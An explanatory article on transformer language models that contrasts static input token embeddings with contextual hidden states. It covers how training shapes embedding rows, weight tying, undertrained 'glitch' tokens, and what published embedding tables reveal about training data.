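# Input token embeddings and contextual hidden states in transformer language models: what each represents, and why the input layer is studied less

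## How a language model turns text into vectors

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next unit of a text. Nearly all large language models are transformers, a design that researchers at Google published in 2017. A transformer works on numbers, so it first replaces each unit of text with a vector, which is a list of numbers. The model stores one vector, called an input embedding, for every unit in its vocabulary and uses the same vector wherever that unit occurs. The rest of the network turns these embeddings, layer by layer, into hidden states, which are vectors that depend on the surrounding text.

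Input embeddings and hidden states are easy to confuse because both are lists of numbers of the same length, and papers use the word "embedding" for both. Interpretability research, which uses a network's internal numbers to work out what the network computes, has concentrated on hidden states and mostly skipped input embeddings. Whether that choice makes sense depends on what information each kind of vector can hold, which depends on how the model produces it.

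### From a sentence to a prediction

The example in this section is a decoder-only transformer, the type behind the GPT, Llama and Gemma models, processing the text "They walked along the river bank". "Decoder-only" here means that each position in the text receives information only from itself and earlier positions.

A separate program, the tokenizer, first cuts the text into tokens. A token is a word, a piece of a word, a punctuation mark or a byte, and it comes from a vocabulary that the developers fix before training. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens for two open models. OpenAI built it with byte pair encoding, which starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges the pair that most often occurs together. Common words end up as single tokens, while rarer words are split into several. A few tokens represent no text and only mark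 where a chat message begins or ends. If all six words of the example are single tokens, the tokenizer outputs six whole numbers, each identifying one vocabulary entry.

The model uses each number to look up a row in its embedding table, $W_E$. This matrix has one row for each of the $|V|$ tokens in the vocabulary and $d$ columns, where $d$ is the width of the model (2,880 in both gpt-oss models). *Notes on the Mathematical Structure of GPT LLM Architectures* (2024) defines the same step as a matrix multiplication. The token becomes a vector of length $|V|$, with a one at the token's position and zeros everywhere else, and multiplying this vector by the table picks out one row. This definition makes it clearer that the table is an ordinary weight matrix, trained along with the model's other weights.

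Write $t_i$ for the token at position $i$, and $x_i^l$ for the vector at that position after block $l$. The vector that enters the first block, at layer 0, is then, in the form that Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use in their survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve*,

$$x_i^0 = W_E[t_i] + p_i$$

where $p_i$ is a vector for the position. Many newer models leave $p_i$ out.

A block has two parts, attention and a feed-forward network (often called the MLP), and each part adds its output to the vector already there. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, the update is

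$$x_i^{\text{mid},l} = x_i^{l-1} + \text{Attn}^l(x_1^{l-1}, \dots, x_i^{l-1})$$

$$x_i^{l} = x_i^{\text{mid},l} + \text{FFN}^l(x_i^{\text{mid},l})$$

Both lines leave out a normalization step that rescales the vector before each part uses it. The feed-forward part takes in only the vector at position $i$. In a standard transformer, only attention carries information from one position to another.

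Attention consists of several heads that work in parallel. A single head computes

$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j^{l-1} W_{OV}$$

which is a weighted sum over the current position and all earlier ones, with each vector first passing through a learned matrix $W_{OV}$. The weights $a_{ij}$ are positive and add up to one. To get them, the head computes a "query" vector from position $i$ and a "key" vector from each position $j$, takes the dot product of the query with each key, and divides by a constant. The softmax function turns the resulting scores into proportions. A high score for "river" at the position of "bank" means that the head copies a transformed version of the "river" vector into the "bank" position.

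Each part of the model adds its output to the vector at a position, so that vector is the original embedding plus the output of every layer so far. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum the residual stream. The input embedding is still one term in the last hidden state, though it may be a small one. In *Scaling Embeddings Outperforms Scaling Experts in Language Models*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured an early version of their model, which has a larger input layer than usual. The output of the first attention part had about ten times the magnitude of the vector from the embedding layer. When they scaled the embeddings up, the training loss fell by 0.02.

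After the last block, $L$, the model multiplies the hidden state at the final position, $x_n^L$, by the unembedding matrix, $W_U$. The product, $x_n^L W_U$, contains one score per vocabulary entry, and softmax turns these scores into probabilities for the next token. Some models use the same matrix for the unembedding and the embedding table, $W_E$, while others learn two. The system picks a token, appends it to the text, looks up its row in $W_E$ and repeats.

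### "Bank" after "river" and after "savings"

A model with two dimensions is small enough to calculate by hand. The numbers here are invented. Call the first dimension "water" and the second "money" (the dimensions of a real model come with no such labels), and let the table hold three rows:

- river = (2, 0)
- savings = (0, 2)
- bank = (1, 1)

The model has one block with one attention head. It has no feed-forward layer, no normalization and no position vectors. Its learned matrices leave every vector unchanged, so the queries and keys are the vectors themselves.

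In the text "river bank", the score between "bank" and "river" is 1×2 + 1×0 = 2. The score between "bank" and itself is 1×1 + 1×1 = 2. The scores are equal, so each word gets a weight of one half, and the head outputs ½(2, 0) + ½(1, 1) = (1.5, 0.5). Adding this to the original row for "bank", (1, 1), gives (2.5, 1.5). The same arithmetic for "savings bank" gives (1.5, 2.5).

| Text | "bank" at layer 0 | Attention output | "bank" after the block |
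|---|---|---|---|
| river bank | (1, 1) | (1.5, 0.5) | (2.5, 1.5) |
| savings bank | (1, 1) | (0.5, 1.5) | (1.5, 2.5) |
| bank river | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (2, 2) |

In the first two texts, "bank" starts from the same row but ends with different vectors, one weighted towards water and the other towards money. In the third text, "bank" comes first and can attend only to itself, so its hidden state stays evenly balanced between the two meanings, like the original row. In a decoder-only model, later words can't affect earlier hidden states, so if a later word shows which kind of bank the writer meant, that information can appear only from that word's position onwards.

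The row for "bank" in the table is still (1, 1) after all three runs.

### Two kinds of vector

An input embedding is a vector of parameters, which are learned during training and saved in the model file. Hidden states are activations, which the model computes when it runs on a particular text, so the file doesn't contain them.

The embedding table has one row per vocabulary entry, while a hidden state belongs to one occurrence of a token after one block. The larger gpt-oss model has 201,088 input embeddings, whatever the input text. It also has 36 blocks, so a text of 1,000 tokens produces 36,000 hidden states. If "bank" occurs five times in that text, 180 of those hidden states belong to "bank". "The embedding of *bank*" therefore identifies a single vector when it refers to the input embedding, but when it refers to a hidden state, the text, position and block must also be specified.

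The embedding table stays fixed after training unless someone trains the model further, but the model computes hidden states anew on each run. The same text run through the same model gives the same hidden states, apart from rounding differences, and adding words to the end of a text does not change the hidden states of the earlier words.

Input embeddings and hidden states share a vector space. Each block adds its output to the vector it received, so the two must have the same number of dimensions, and one can subtract them or measure the angle between them. This is probably one reason both are called "embeddings". Elhage and colleagues avoid the name for hidden states because they suspect that the residual stream at a position often uses part of its capacity for information about other tokens, which the phrase "the embedding of this token" does not suggest.

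### What layer 0 contains

In many models, the layer 0 vector is just the token's row of the embedding matrix. In the rest, it also includes other information, which varies by model.

Attention as described above does not depend on word order, because a weighted sum is the same in any order. Models therefore need another way to account for position. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) explains that the smallest GPT-2 (2019) has a second learned table with one vector for each of 1,024 positions, and that it accepts prompts of at most 1,024 tokens. GPT-2 adds the position vector to the token's row before the first block. "Bank" as the fifth token and "bank" as the five-hundredth therefore enter the network as different vectors, but neither contains any information about the neighbouring words.

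Most newer models use rotary encoding instead. It rotates each query and key by an angle that grows with its position, so the score between two tokens depends on the distance between them. The rotation is applied inside attention, not to the residual stream. *Gemma* (2024) describes Google's open models of that name, which use rotary encoding in every layer and no position vectors at the input. Here $p_i$ disappears from the formula, and layer 0 holds only the token's row, perhaps multiplied by a constant. In some recent designs, only part of the network uses rotary encoding. In *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture*, the Qwen Team (2026) kept it in the attention layers that can reach the whole text, which make up one layer in four, while the other three process the tokens in order. Removing rotary encoding made little difference during pretraining, but after later training the model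 more often failed to stop generating.

A newer complication goes further, because it brings context into layer 0 itself. LongCat-Flash-Lite, the model that Liu and colleagues trained, has additional tables with rows for short sequences of tokens. In its simplest form, the input vector is the average

$$x_i^0 = \frac{1}{N}\left( E_0(t_i) + \sum_{n=2}^{N} E_n\big(\mathcal{H}_n(t_{i-n+1}, \dots, t_i)\big) \right)$$

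$E_0$ is the ordinary table. $\mathcal{H}_n$ is a fixed hash function that converts the last $n$ tokens into a row number in the extra table $E_n$. With $N = 2$, "bank" after "river" and "bank" after "savings" would normally draw on different rows of $E_2$, so their vectors would already differ before any attention. There are far more token pairs than rows, however, so unrelated pairs sometimes share one. In the paper's experiments, values of $N$ between 3 and 5 worked about equally well. In such a model, only the rows of $E_0$ are input embeddings in the strict sense, and the vectors at layer 0 already include some context.

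Some input vectors don't correspond to any token. In DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a separate network converts an image into a grid of vectors, which the system inserts among the text vectors in the input sequence. They have the same width as the text vectors, but the network computes them from the image, so they aren't in the embedding table.

Qwen3.8-Flash-Next carries four parallel vectors at each position instead of the usual one. Each part of a block takes a gated mixture of them as input, so "the hidden state" after a block is a set of four vectors. The basic distinction between stored and computed vectors still holds, but a result about "layer 0" or "the residual stream" in one model may concern a slightly different object in another.

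### Where the words "static" and "contextual" come from

Word vectors are older than transformers. Word2vec (2013) and GloVe (2014) each learned one vector per word, based on which words occur near each other in a large body of text. Researchers then used these vectors as inputs to other programs, such as classifiers or translation systems. A word with several meanings still got only one vector, so "bank" had the same vector whether it meant the side of a river or a place to keep savings.

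In 2018, ELMo gave a word such as "bank" a different vector in each sentence. It ran a recurrent network, an older design that processes text one word after another, over the sentence in both directions and used the network's internal states as the vectors. BERT did the same with a transformer later that year. Its training masks some of the tokens, and the network predicts them from the text on both sides, so a BERT hidden state, unlike one in a decoder-only model, also draws on the words that come after. These vectors became known as "contextual" or "contextualized" embeddings, and the older kind, with one vector per word, came to be called "static".

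Models that produce contextual vectors still start from static ones, although the terms can suggest that one replaced the other. BERT has an embedding table at its input, as do later decoder-only language models. A row of that table is static in the same sense as a word2vec vector, but it only has to be useful to the blocks that come after it, whereas a word2vec vector is the finished product.

In a third use, perhaps now the most familiar outside research, "embedding" means a vector that represents a whole sentence or document rather than a single token. Search systems compute one for each document and one for the user's query, then return the documents whose vectors are closest to the query's. *EmbeddingGemma* (2025) describes a model built to produce such vectors and reports its scores on classification, clustering, and finding the right code for a question in plain language. A common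 way to make these vectors is to average the model's final-layer hidden states over all positions, after training the model so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors.

### How large the table is

The table contains $|V| \times d$ numbers. For gpt-oss that is 201,088 × 2,880, or about 579 million. OpenAI lists 1.16 billion parameters for "embed + unembed" because these models learn the two matrices separately.

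Whether 579 million parameters is a lot depends on the size of the rest of the model. *Introducing Gemma 3 270M* (Lacombe and Kenealy, 2025) describes a small Google model in which 170 million of the 270 million parameters are embeddings. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) gives the parameter counts for larger models in the same family, which have the same vocabulary size of roughly 260,000 tokens.

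| Model | Embedding table (parameters) | Whole model (parameters) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 170 million | 270 million | 63% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 302 million | 1.0 billion | 30% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.4 billion | 27.4 billion | 5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.58 billion | 20.9 billion | 2.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.58 billion | 116.8 billion | 0.5% |

The embedding table's share of parameters falls as models grow because the table grows only in proportion to the width, while the matrices inside a block grow roughly with the square of the width. Larger models usually have more blocks as well. The two gpt-oss models have the same width and vocabulary, so their tables are the same size. In very small models, the table can hold most of the parameters. Ettin-17m, for example, has 12.9 million embedding parameters out of 16.8 million (*Seq vs Seq*, 2025). In *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026),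 Park, Kim and colleagues call the table's overhead negligible above 100 billion parameters and give this as a reason to choose a larger vocabulary.

Vocabularies have grown. *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization* (Kadav, Flores and colleagues, 2026) lists 50,257 entries for GPT-2 and 201,088 for gpt-oss, and 32,000 for Llama 2 and 202,048 for Llama 4. The growth is not uniform, since Microsoft's Phi-3-mini had fewer entries than Phi-2. The paper also notes that the input side of the model does less work per token than the output side. The input side fetches one row per token, which in gpt-oss is 2,880 numbers, whereas the output side uses the entire unembedding for every token it generates. OpenAI's count of "active" parameters, those used for any one token, therefore includes the unembedding but not the embedding table.

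Lookup takes little compute, which is also why some developers have begun to put far more parameters into tables. LongCat-Flash-Lite devotes over 30 billion of its 68.5 billion parameters to embeddings, most of them in the rows for token sequences. The Qwen Team added 51 billion parameters of such tables to a model of 125 billion, though these feed in at the second layer and not at the input. DeepSeek-AI added 196 billion to a model of 552 billion. Liu and colleagues advise against putting more than half of a model's parameters into tables, because beyond about that point their models did better when the same parameters went into the blocks.

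## How training shapes an input embedding

The embedding table starts as random numbers, so a new row carries no information about its token. All the information in a row comes from small corrections made during training. In a model with a separate unembedding, those corrections come only from places in the training text where the row's token occurs.

### The gradient of one row

Write $q_i(v)$ for the probability that the model gives, at position $i$ of a training text, to $v$ as the next token. The loss for a text of $n$ tokens is

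$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i=1}^{n-1} \log q_i(t_{i+1})$$

which is high when the model gave low probabilities to the tokens that actually followed. The gradient of the loss measures how fast the loss would rise if each weight went up slightly. Training computes it and then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

For the embedding table, the calculation is short. Let $\delta_i = \partial \mathcal{L} / \partial x_i^0$ be the gradient with respect to the layer 0 vector at position $i$. This is the error signal that reaches the bottom of the network after passing backwards through all the blocks. A small change to the row for token $v$ changes $x_i^0$ by the same amount wherever $t_i = v$, and changes no other layer 0 vector. The chain rule then gives

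$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W_E[v]} = \sum_{i\,:\,t_i = v} \delta_i$$

The gradient of a row is the sum of the error signals from every position where its token occurs. If the token does not occur in a batch, the set of texts that the model processes between two updates, the row's gradient for that batch is zero. Hayou and Liu (2025) point out in *Optimal Embedding Learning Rate in LLMs* that this leaves many rows with a zero gradient.

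When a model trains on the text "They walked along the river bank until dusk", the row for "bank" receives an error signal from the one position where the word appears. That signal includes the error in predicting the next word, "until", and part of the error in predicting "dusk", because later positions can attend to "bank". *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) makes the general point that a token's vector receives gradient from the predictions of all the tokens that follow it in the sequence. The row for "savings" receives no gradient from this text because the word doesn't appear in it.

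The unembedding works differently. It also holds one vector per token, which most papers call an output row (in the notation used here it is a column of $W_U$). Write $u_v$ for it. The score of token $v$ at position $i$ is the dot product of $u_v$ with the last hidden state $x_i^L$, and the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial u_v} = \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} \big( q_i(v) - [t_{i+1} = v] \big)\, x_i^L$$

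where the square bracket is 1 if $v$ really came next and 0 otherwise. This sum runs over every position, whether or not $v$ occurs in the text. Softmax never gives a probability of exactly zero, so every output row changes at every step. *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (2026), which is about recovering private text from gradients, describes the effect. Each step moves the correct token's output row towards the current hidden state and moves all the others away from it, in proportion to the probability that the model gave them.

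A text of 1,000 tokens can therefore send gradient to at most 1,000 of the 201,088 input rows in gpt-oss, but it sends gradient to all 201,088 output rows. New tokens added to a finished model make up only a small fraction of ordinary text, so, as *Token Distillation* (2025) notes, most updates leave their input rows unchanged and only train the output side to give them low probabilities.

Frequent tokens get more training than rare ones. Hayou and Liu analysed a simplified model with only an embedding table and an output matrix, and found that a row's average gradient is proportional to how often its token occurs. Large models are usually trained with Adam, which divides each entry of the gradient by a running estimate of its recent size, so a rare token can produce a larger step than its raw gradient would suggest. From their analysis, Hayou and Liu conclude that the embedding table needs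 its own learning rate, larger than the rate for the transformer blocks by a factor that grows roughly with the square root of the model's width. They report better results from a one-billion-parameter model trained this way.

### One row for all contexts

Training text uses "bank" in passages about rivers, savings, blood donation and much else, and all of these send error signals to the same row. The row stops moving in any consistent direction once the signals cancel on average:

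$$\mathbb{E}\left[\delta_i \mid t_i = v\right] = 0$$

Individual error signals can still be nonzero. A sentence about a river may push the row for "bank" one way while a sentence about a loan pushes it another. The finished row is a compromise across all the contexts in which the token occurred, and common contexts influence it more. If nine out of ten occurrences of "bank" concern money, those passages contribute nine times as many error signals as the rest.

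A compromise of this kind may well hold several meanings at once in different directions, as the row (1, 1) for "bank" did in the invented two-dimensional model, so it need not blur them into an average. The blocks can use the surrounding words to work out which meaning applies, so a good row is one that makes this easy.

### The direct path from input to output

One part of this training signal is simple enough to analyse exactly. Elhage and colleagues consider a "zero-layer" transformer, which has an embedding table and an unembedding but no blocks. It looks up the current token's row and multiplies it by $W_U$. All its predictions are therefore contained in the product

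$$W_E W_U$$

a matrix with one row and one column per vocabulary entry. The entry for the pair $(a, b)$ is the score that the model gives to $b$ when the current token is $a$. Since the model has no information about earlier tokens, the best it can do is to match how often each token follows each other token. Linguists call these pair counts bigram statistics, and the best possible scores are their logarithms, up to a constant for each $a$.

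The gradient shows how training gets there. Without blocks, the error signal at position $i$ is

$$\delta_i = \sum_{v} \big( q_i(v) - [t_{i+1} = v] \big)\, u_v$$

so each step moves the current token's input row towards the output row of the token that followed and away from the output rows of tokens that the model predicted too strongly. The signals balance when the predicted probabilities match the real frequencies. For a vocabulary the size of gpt-oss's, however, the full table of pairs has about 40 billion entries, while $W_E$ and $W_U$ together hold only 1.16 billion numbers. The product can only approximate the bigram statistics.

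The same product appears in every larger transformer, because the original embedding remains one term of the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues call this route from embedding to unembedding the direct path. Its contribution to the prediction depends only on the current token, so it favours the same next tokens for "bank" after "river" as after "savings". The blocks also learn many regularities about which tokens follow which, and the direct path tends to capture those the blocks don't. Elhage and colleagues give the example that "Obama" often follows "Barack", which no general rule of grammar would predict.

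The direct path also explains why the unembedding is not the inverse of the embedding, despite its name. If it were, the direct path would always predict that the current token will repeat.

Other error signals reach a row through attention and the feed-forward layers, and they can reflect wider context. In *Context Staircase*, Yao, Hang and Xu (2026) studied the order in which the two kinds of information enter the table. They define a series of statistics for each token, starting with order zero, the distribution of the correct prediction given that the token is present. Order one is the joint distribution of the prediction and one other token in the context, and each higher order adds another context token. In small models trained on artificial tasks, the rows first came to resemble the order-zero statistics and only later the higher-order ones. When the task was addition, for example,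 the rows for the numbers first fell into numerical order, and a split between odd and even numbers appeared later.

Yao and colleagues explain this order through the gradient. Its terms for higher-order statistics contain products of more embedding vectors, so these terms are tiny when all the embeddings start out small. They catch up with the lower-order terms as the weights grow. The derivation assumes unusually small starting weights, so it does not by itself show that ordinary language models learn in this order, but Yao and colleagues also tested the idea on a real language-model training run.

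### What saved checkpoints show

A few developers release checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, along with the finished model. In *Vocabulary Embeddings Organize Linguistic Structure Early in Language Model Training*, Papadimitriou and Prince (2025) used 153 checkpoints of Pythia-12B and 186 of OLMo-7B to follow the embedding table through training. Both models are untied, so the input rows receive no gradient from the output side.

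Individual coordinates have no fixed meaning, so Papadimitriou and Prince measured the distances between the rows for pairs of words at each checkpoint. They checked whether pairs that were close in the table were also close according to outside data. For meaning, they used human similarity ratings of word pairs from WordSim-353 and SimLex-999, as well as distances between GloVe vectors. For grammar, they used parts of speech, the tags that Wiktionary gives to words, and VerbNet, which groups verbs by the constructions they can appear in. They analyzed only tokens that are whole words.

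The match with human ratings and grammatical data rose fast. For SimLex-999, it neared its final level within the first 10,000 of about 142,000 training steps. In Pythia, the grammatical measures peaked at around 15% of training and then settled somewhat lower. OLMo behaved much the same, except that its match with parts of speech kept rising after the initial jump. Pythia also had an exception, as its match with the combination of part of speech and Wiktionary tags rose more steadily and levelled off later than its match with either alone.

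The trained embedding rows matched judgments of similarity ("car" and "truck") much better than judgments of relatedness ("car" and "road"), with correlations of 0.56 and 0.21 in Pythia. The correlations for GloVe vectors were much closer, at 0.59 and 0.50, possibly because GloVe is trained to reproduce which words occur near each other, as "car" and "road" do. A transformer can get information about nearby words through attention, so its input rows may not need to store as much of it.

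Word frequency made a large difference to how quickly embeddings settled. Papadimitriou and Prince divided the 1,000 most frequent words into ten groups of 100 and compared each group's distances at every checkpoint with its final distances. The 100 most frequent words settled clearly faster than even the next 100, but rarer words moved further each time they appeared. Both patterns would be expected if frequent words get many small corrections and rare words get a few large ones, and Adam's rescaling may contribute. Frequency is hard to separate from grammatical role here because the most frequent words are mostly function words such as "the" and "of".

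Only the 100 most frequent words lost all trace of their random starting values. In the less frequent groups, the distances between trained rows still correlated with the distances between the words' initial random vectors. Some of the structure in a trained embedding table therefore comes from the random initialization, so a researcher who finds two uncommon words unexpectedly close together can't assume that the model learned this from the text.

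The rows kept moving long after the linguistic measures had levelled off. Words of similar frequency rank slowly moved closer together throughout training. Between step 20,000 and the end, the word pairs that moved closer together the most were rare technical nouns and their plurals. Papadimitriou and Prince suggest that the model was still learning what such words mean, since a noun and its plural mean nearly the same thing. This fits the gradient rule, because the model needs much more text before a rare noun's row has received a useful number of corrections.

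The input and output tables matched the linguistic data about equally well, but their correlation with each other was fairly low. It peaked at around 15% of training and then fell.

### When one table does both jobs

In a tied model, $W_E$ and $W_U$ are the same matrix, so each row receives both the input gradient, summed over the positions where its token occurs, and the output gradient, summed over all positions. GPT-2, BERT and Google's Gemma models are tied. Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and OLMo 2 are untied, and Qwen3 is tied only in its smaller models.

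In *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026) compared tied and untied versions of OLMo-1B to find out which of the two jobs shapes the shared table more. They first fitted a linear map from each untied matrix to the tied one, because separately trained models have unrelated coordinate systems. Then they measured the average cosine similarity between the vectors for the same token. The tied table's average similarity was 0.719 with the untied output matrix and 0.525 with the untied input matrix. They also counted how many of each token's ten nearest neighbours were the same in both matrices, a measure that needs no map.

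| Tied model and untied model | Measure | Tied table vs untied output | Tied table vs untied input |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B and OLMo-1B-0724 | cosine similarity | 0.719 | 0.525 |
| OLMo-1B and OLMo-1B-0724 | shared neighbours | 73% | 50% |
| GPT-Neo-2.7B and Pythia-2.8B | cosine similarity | 0.637 | 0.507 |
| GPT-Neo-2.7B and Pythia-2.8B | shared neighbours | 41% | 37% |
| Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B | shared neighbours | 71% | 37% |

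The result has the same direction in all three pairs, although none is a perfect comparison. The two OLMo models were trained on different versions of the same dataset, and the Qwen models differ in size. Part of the gap may also come from random initialization. If untied input rows keep traces of it, as Papadimitriou and Prince found, no other model's table could match those traces. The untied OLMo's input matrix was still slightly more like its own output matrix (0.574) than like the tied table.

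To find the cause, Lopardo and colleagues trained a tied OLMo-1B from scratch and recorded the size of the gradients from the input and output sides during the first 1,000 steps. About 70% of the total came from the output side. In untied models, the output matrix also changes faster than the input matrix. By step 20,000, the output matrix of the untied OLMo-1B had a cosine similarity of 0.56 with its random starting values, compared with 0.87 for the input matrix.

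Lopardo and colleagues also used the tuned lens, which fits a linear map for each layer to turn its hidden states into next-token predictions. They then measured how far these predictions were from the model's final ones. At the input layer, the distance was about 9.2 bits in the tied OLMo and 7.0 bits in the untied one. The other two pairs had larger gaps between the tied and untied models, which mostly closed by about the tenth layer. Some distance is unavoidable in both kinds of model because the input vector contains no context yet. The researchers interpret the extra distance in tied models as a drawback of tying, since the first layers have to start from vectors made for a different purpose. They concede that later layers may make up for it.

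To test whether the gradient imbalance causes the difference, Lopardo and colleagues trained two tied models for 10,000 steps and multiplied the input-side gradients by five in one of them. This raised the similarity with the untied input matrix from 0.216 to 0.222 and lowered the similarity with the untied output matrix from 0.384 to 0.369. Both changes were in the predicted direction, but they were very small for a fivefold increase, and each condition had only one training run. The test may also have had little room to show an effect on the input side, because the untied input matrix was still close to its random starting values at step 10,000, and no change of gradients would make another model resemble those. The intervention did not consistently improve performance on other tasks. The evidence that tied tables resemble output matrices is therefore stronger than the evidence that gradient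 imbalance is the cause.

The rows of GPT-2's tied table are the vectors that enter its first block, but their arrangement reflects their use in prediction as well as their use in that block. Results from Lopardo and colleagues suggest that prediction has the greater influence. Two rows in a tied table may be close because their tokens tend to be plausible in the same places, and the first block may have no use for the similarity. A claim about what transformers need from their input vectors is therefore better tested on an untied model.

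### Tokens that training never reaches

The gradient rule has an odd consequence for vocabulary entries that the training text never contains. In an untied model, the gradient of such a token's input row is zero at every step. The row changes only through weight decay, a common technique that shrinks all weights slightly at each step. With learning rate $\eta$ and decay strength $\lambda$, the row after $T$ steps is

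$$W_E[v]_T = (1 - \eta\lambda)^T \, W_E[v]_0$$

With $\eta\lambda = 0.00003$, for instance, 100,000 steps would shrink the row to about 5% of its original length without changing its random starting direction.

Such tokens exist because developers often build the tokenizer from different text than they train the model on. Byte pair encoding also keeps the intermediate pieces of long tokens. Because GPT-2's vocabulary includes the username "TheNitromeFan", it also includes "TheNitrome", which hardly ever occurs on its own. Even a single document can add such tokens. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) traced several long entries in the vocabulary of StarCoder2, a code model, to one document that repeated a string of placeholder Latin to illustrate long variable names in Java.

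When a user's text contains one of these tokens, the model uses a row that training barely changed, and its output can be bizarre. In *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) asked an OpenAI model about "TheNitrome", without a space, and it discussed curry dishes. When they added a space, the tokenizer split the name into familiar pieces and the model correctly described a game studio. Across seven models with a combined 182,517 tokens, Li and colleagues found 7,895 that a model could not correctly repeat, spell or count the characters of. These "glitch tokens" tended to lie close together in the embedding space.

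Land and Bartolo developed a way to find undertrained tokens from the weights alone. For untied models, they rank the input rows by length, since weight decay has shrunk the unused ones. This doesn't work for tied models, where the output gradient moves every row at every step. There, they use the fact that a token which never comes next has only positive terms in its output gradient:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial u_v} = \sum_{i} q_i(v)\, x_i^L$$

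Each training step pushes an unused token's row away from an average of the hidden states. All unused tokens get nearly the same push, so their rows end up pointing in a similar direction. Land and Bartolo average the rows of a few tokens known to be unused, such as placeholders and bytes that never appear in valid text. They then rank all other tokens by their cosine distance from this average.

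In both cases, they prompted the model to repeat each of the 2% of tokens that looked most suspicious. They counted a token as confirmed if the model never gave it a probability of 1% or more.

| Model | Tied | Vocabulary | Tested | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | yes | 50,257 | 999 | 67 |
| Gemma 7B | yes | 256,000 | 5,117 | 800 |
| Command R+ | yes | 255,029 | 5,012 | 75 |
| Pythia 6.7B | no | 50,277 | 993 | 14 |
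| OLMo v1.7 7B | no | 50,280 | 993 | 178 |
| Llama 3 8B | no | 128,256 | 2,540 | 556 |
| Qwen1.5 32B | no | 151,646 | 2,966 | 2,450 |

Confirmed tokens typically made up between 0.1% and 1% of the vocabulary. Pythia and OLMo use the same tokenizer, which was built from the Pile. Pythia also trained on the Pile, while OLMo trained on other data and had more than ten times as many confirmed tokens as Pythia.

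OLMo's training data is public, unlike that of most models, so Land and Bartolo could count how often each token occurs in the first pass through the data and compare the counts with their indicators. The two correlated strongly at all frequencies, from tokens that never occur to the most common ones. When they prompted OLMo with every token in the vocabulary, 191 failed the repetition test, and more than 90% of these were in the 2% of tokens that the method had singled out.

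How well a row's length indicates an unused token depends on how developers apply weight decay. The first version of OLMo used no weight decay, so unused rows kept their original length and could be identified only from the output rows. Pythia's training code applies decay only to weights that a step uses, so unused rows stay short but do not shrink towards zero. Land and Bartolo note that developers often don't document this choice.

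*MUTANT* (2025) uses the same ideas to compare tokenizers. It describes a tokenizer for multilingual models in which the last tenth of the vocabulary may contain entries that span several words. The researchers trained two tied models, one with this tokenizer and one with an ordinary one. Both vocabularies included dummy tokens that never occurred in the training data. Far fewer real tokens had rows close to the dummies in the model with the new tokenizer.

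*GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher numbers in current models. They tested every vocabulary entry on repetition, spelling and character counting, and 17% of the entries in Llama-3.1-8B and 12% in Qwen3.8-27B failed at least one test. These figures are not comparable with Land and Bartolo's. A model can use a word correctly and still miscount its letters, so many of these tokens are probably not undertrained.

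Their repair leaves the model unchanged and replaces each known glitch token in the input with shorter tokens that spell the same text. Across ten models, this fixed 85% of the glitch tokens on average. That fits the view that the fault often lies in the token's own row, since the same text works when it enters through other rows. But shorter tokens probably also make spelling and counting easier, so the fix rate doesn't measure how many of the original rows were undertrained. Tang and colleagues also cite reports of glitch tokens in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.

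### Inferring training data from the table

If row length reflects how often a token occurred in training, a published embedding table reveals information about undisclosed training data. Finke (2025), in *What GPT-oss Leaks About OpenAI's Training Data*, examined the row lengths in OpenAI's open models. About 936 of the roughly 200,000 rows formed a separate, very short group. Almost all of them belonged to reserved tokens or to bytes that rarely or never occur in valid text, as one would expect of tokens that never appeared in training.

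Among English tokens, the longest rows belonged to very common words and to words typical of reasoning about code. Among tokens in other scripts, many of the longest rows belonged to Chinese phrases from gambling, spam and adult websites. Weight decay should have made these rows short if the phrases had never occurred in training. Finke therefore asked gpt-oss and GPT-5, which shares its tokenizer, to translate the 50 Chinese tokens with the longest rows and name the language of each. The models reliably recognized some of the phrases and consistently failed on others. Finke concluded that OpenAI had trained the models on phrases from adult websites. The recognized phrases also tended to have more search hits on GitHub (a rank correlation of 0.45), which Finke treats as weak evidence that GitHub was one source.

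One commenter on the article objected that row length depends on many factors, and that the argument assumes an untied table and a particular form of weight decay. The gpt-oss models do have an untied table, but the form of weight decay is unknown. The objection applies less to the recognition test. An untied model can read a token only through its input row, and a row that never received a gradient holds no information about what the token means, so if a model reliably translates a phrase stored as a single token, that token must have appeared in its training data. A failure to translate is harder to interpret. Finke considers it unlikely that the unrecognized phrases were in the training data, but their long rows suggest that they were, perhaps only in lists of spam from which the model couldn't learn their meaning.

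The output side can reveal training data too. Miyashita (2026), in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, broke down the output matrices of gpt-oss-120b and two smaller models into their main directions, without running the models. The tokens that score highest along each direction form clusters, from which Miyashita infers what the training data contained.

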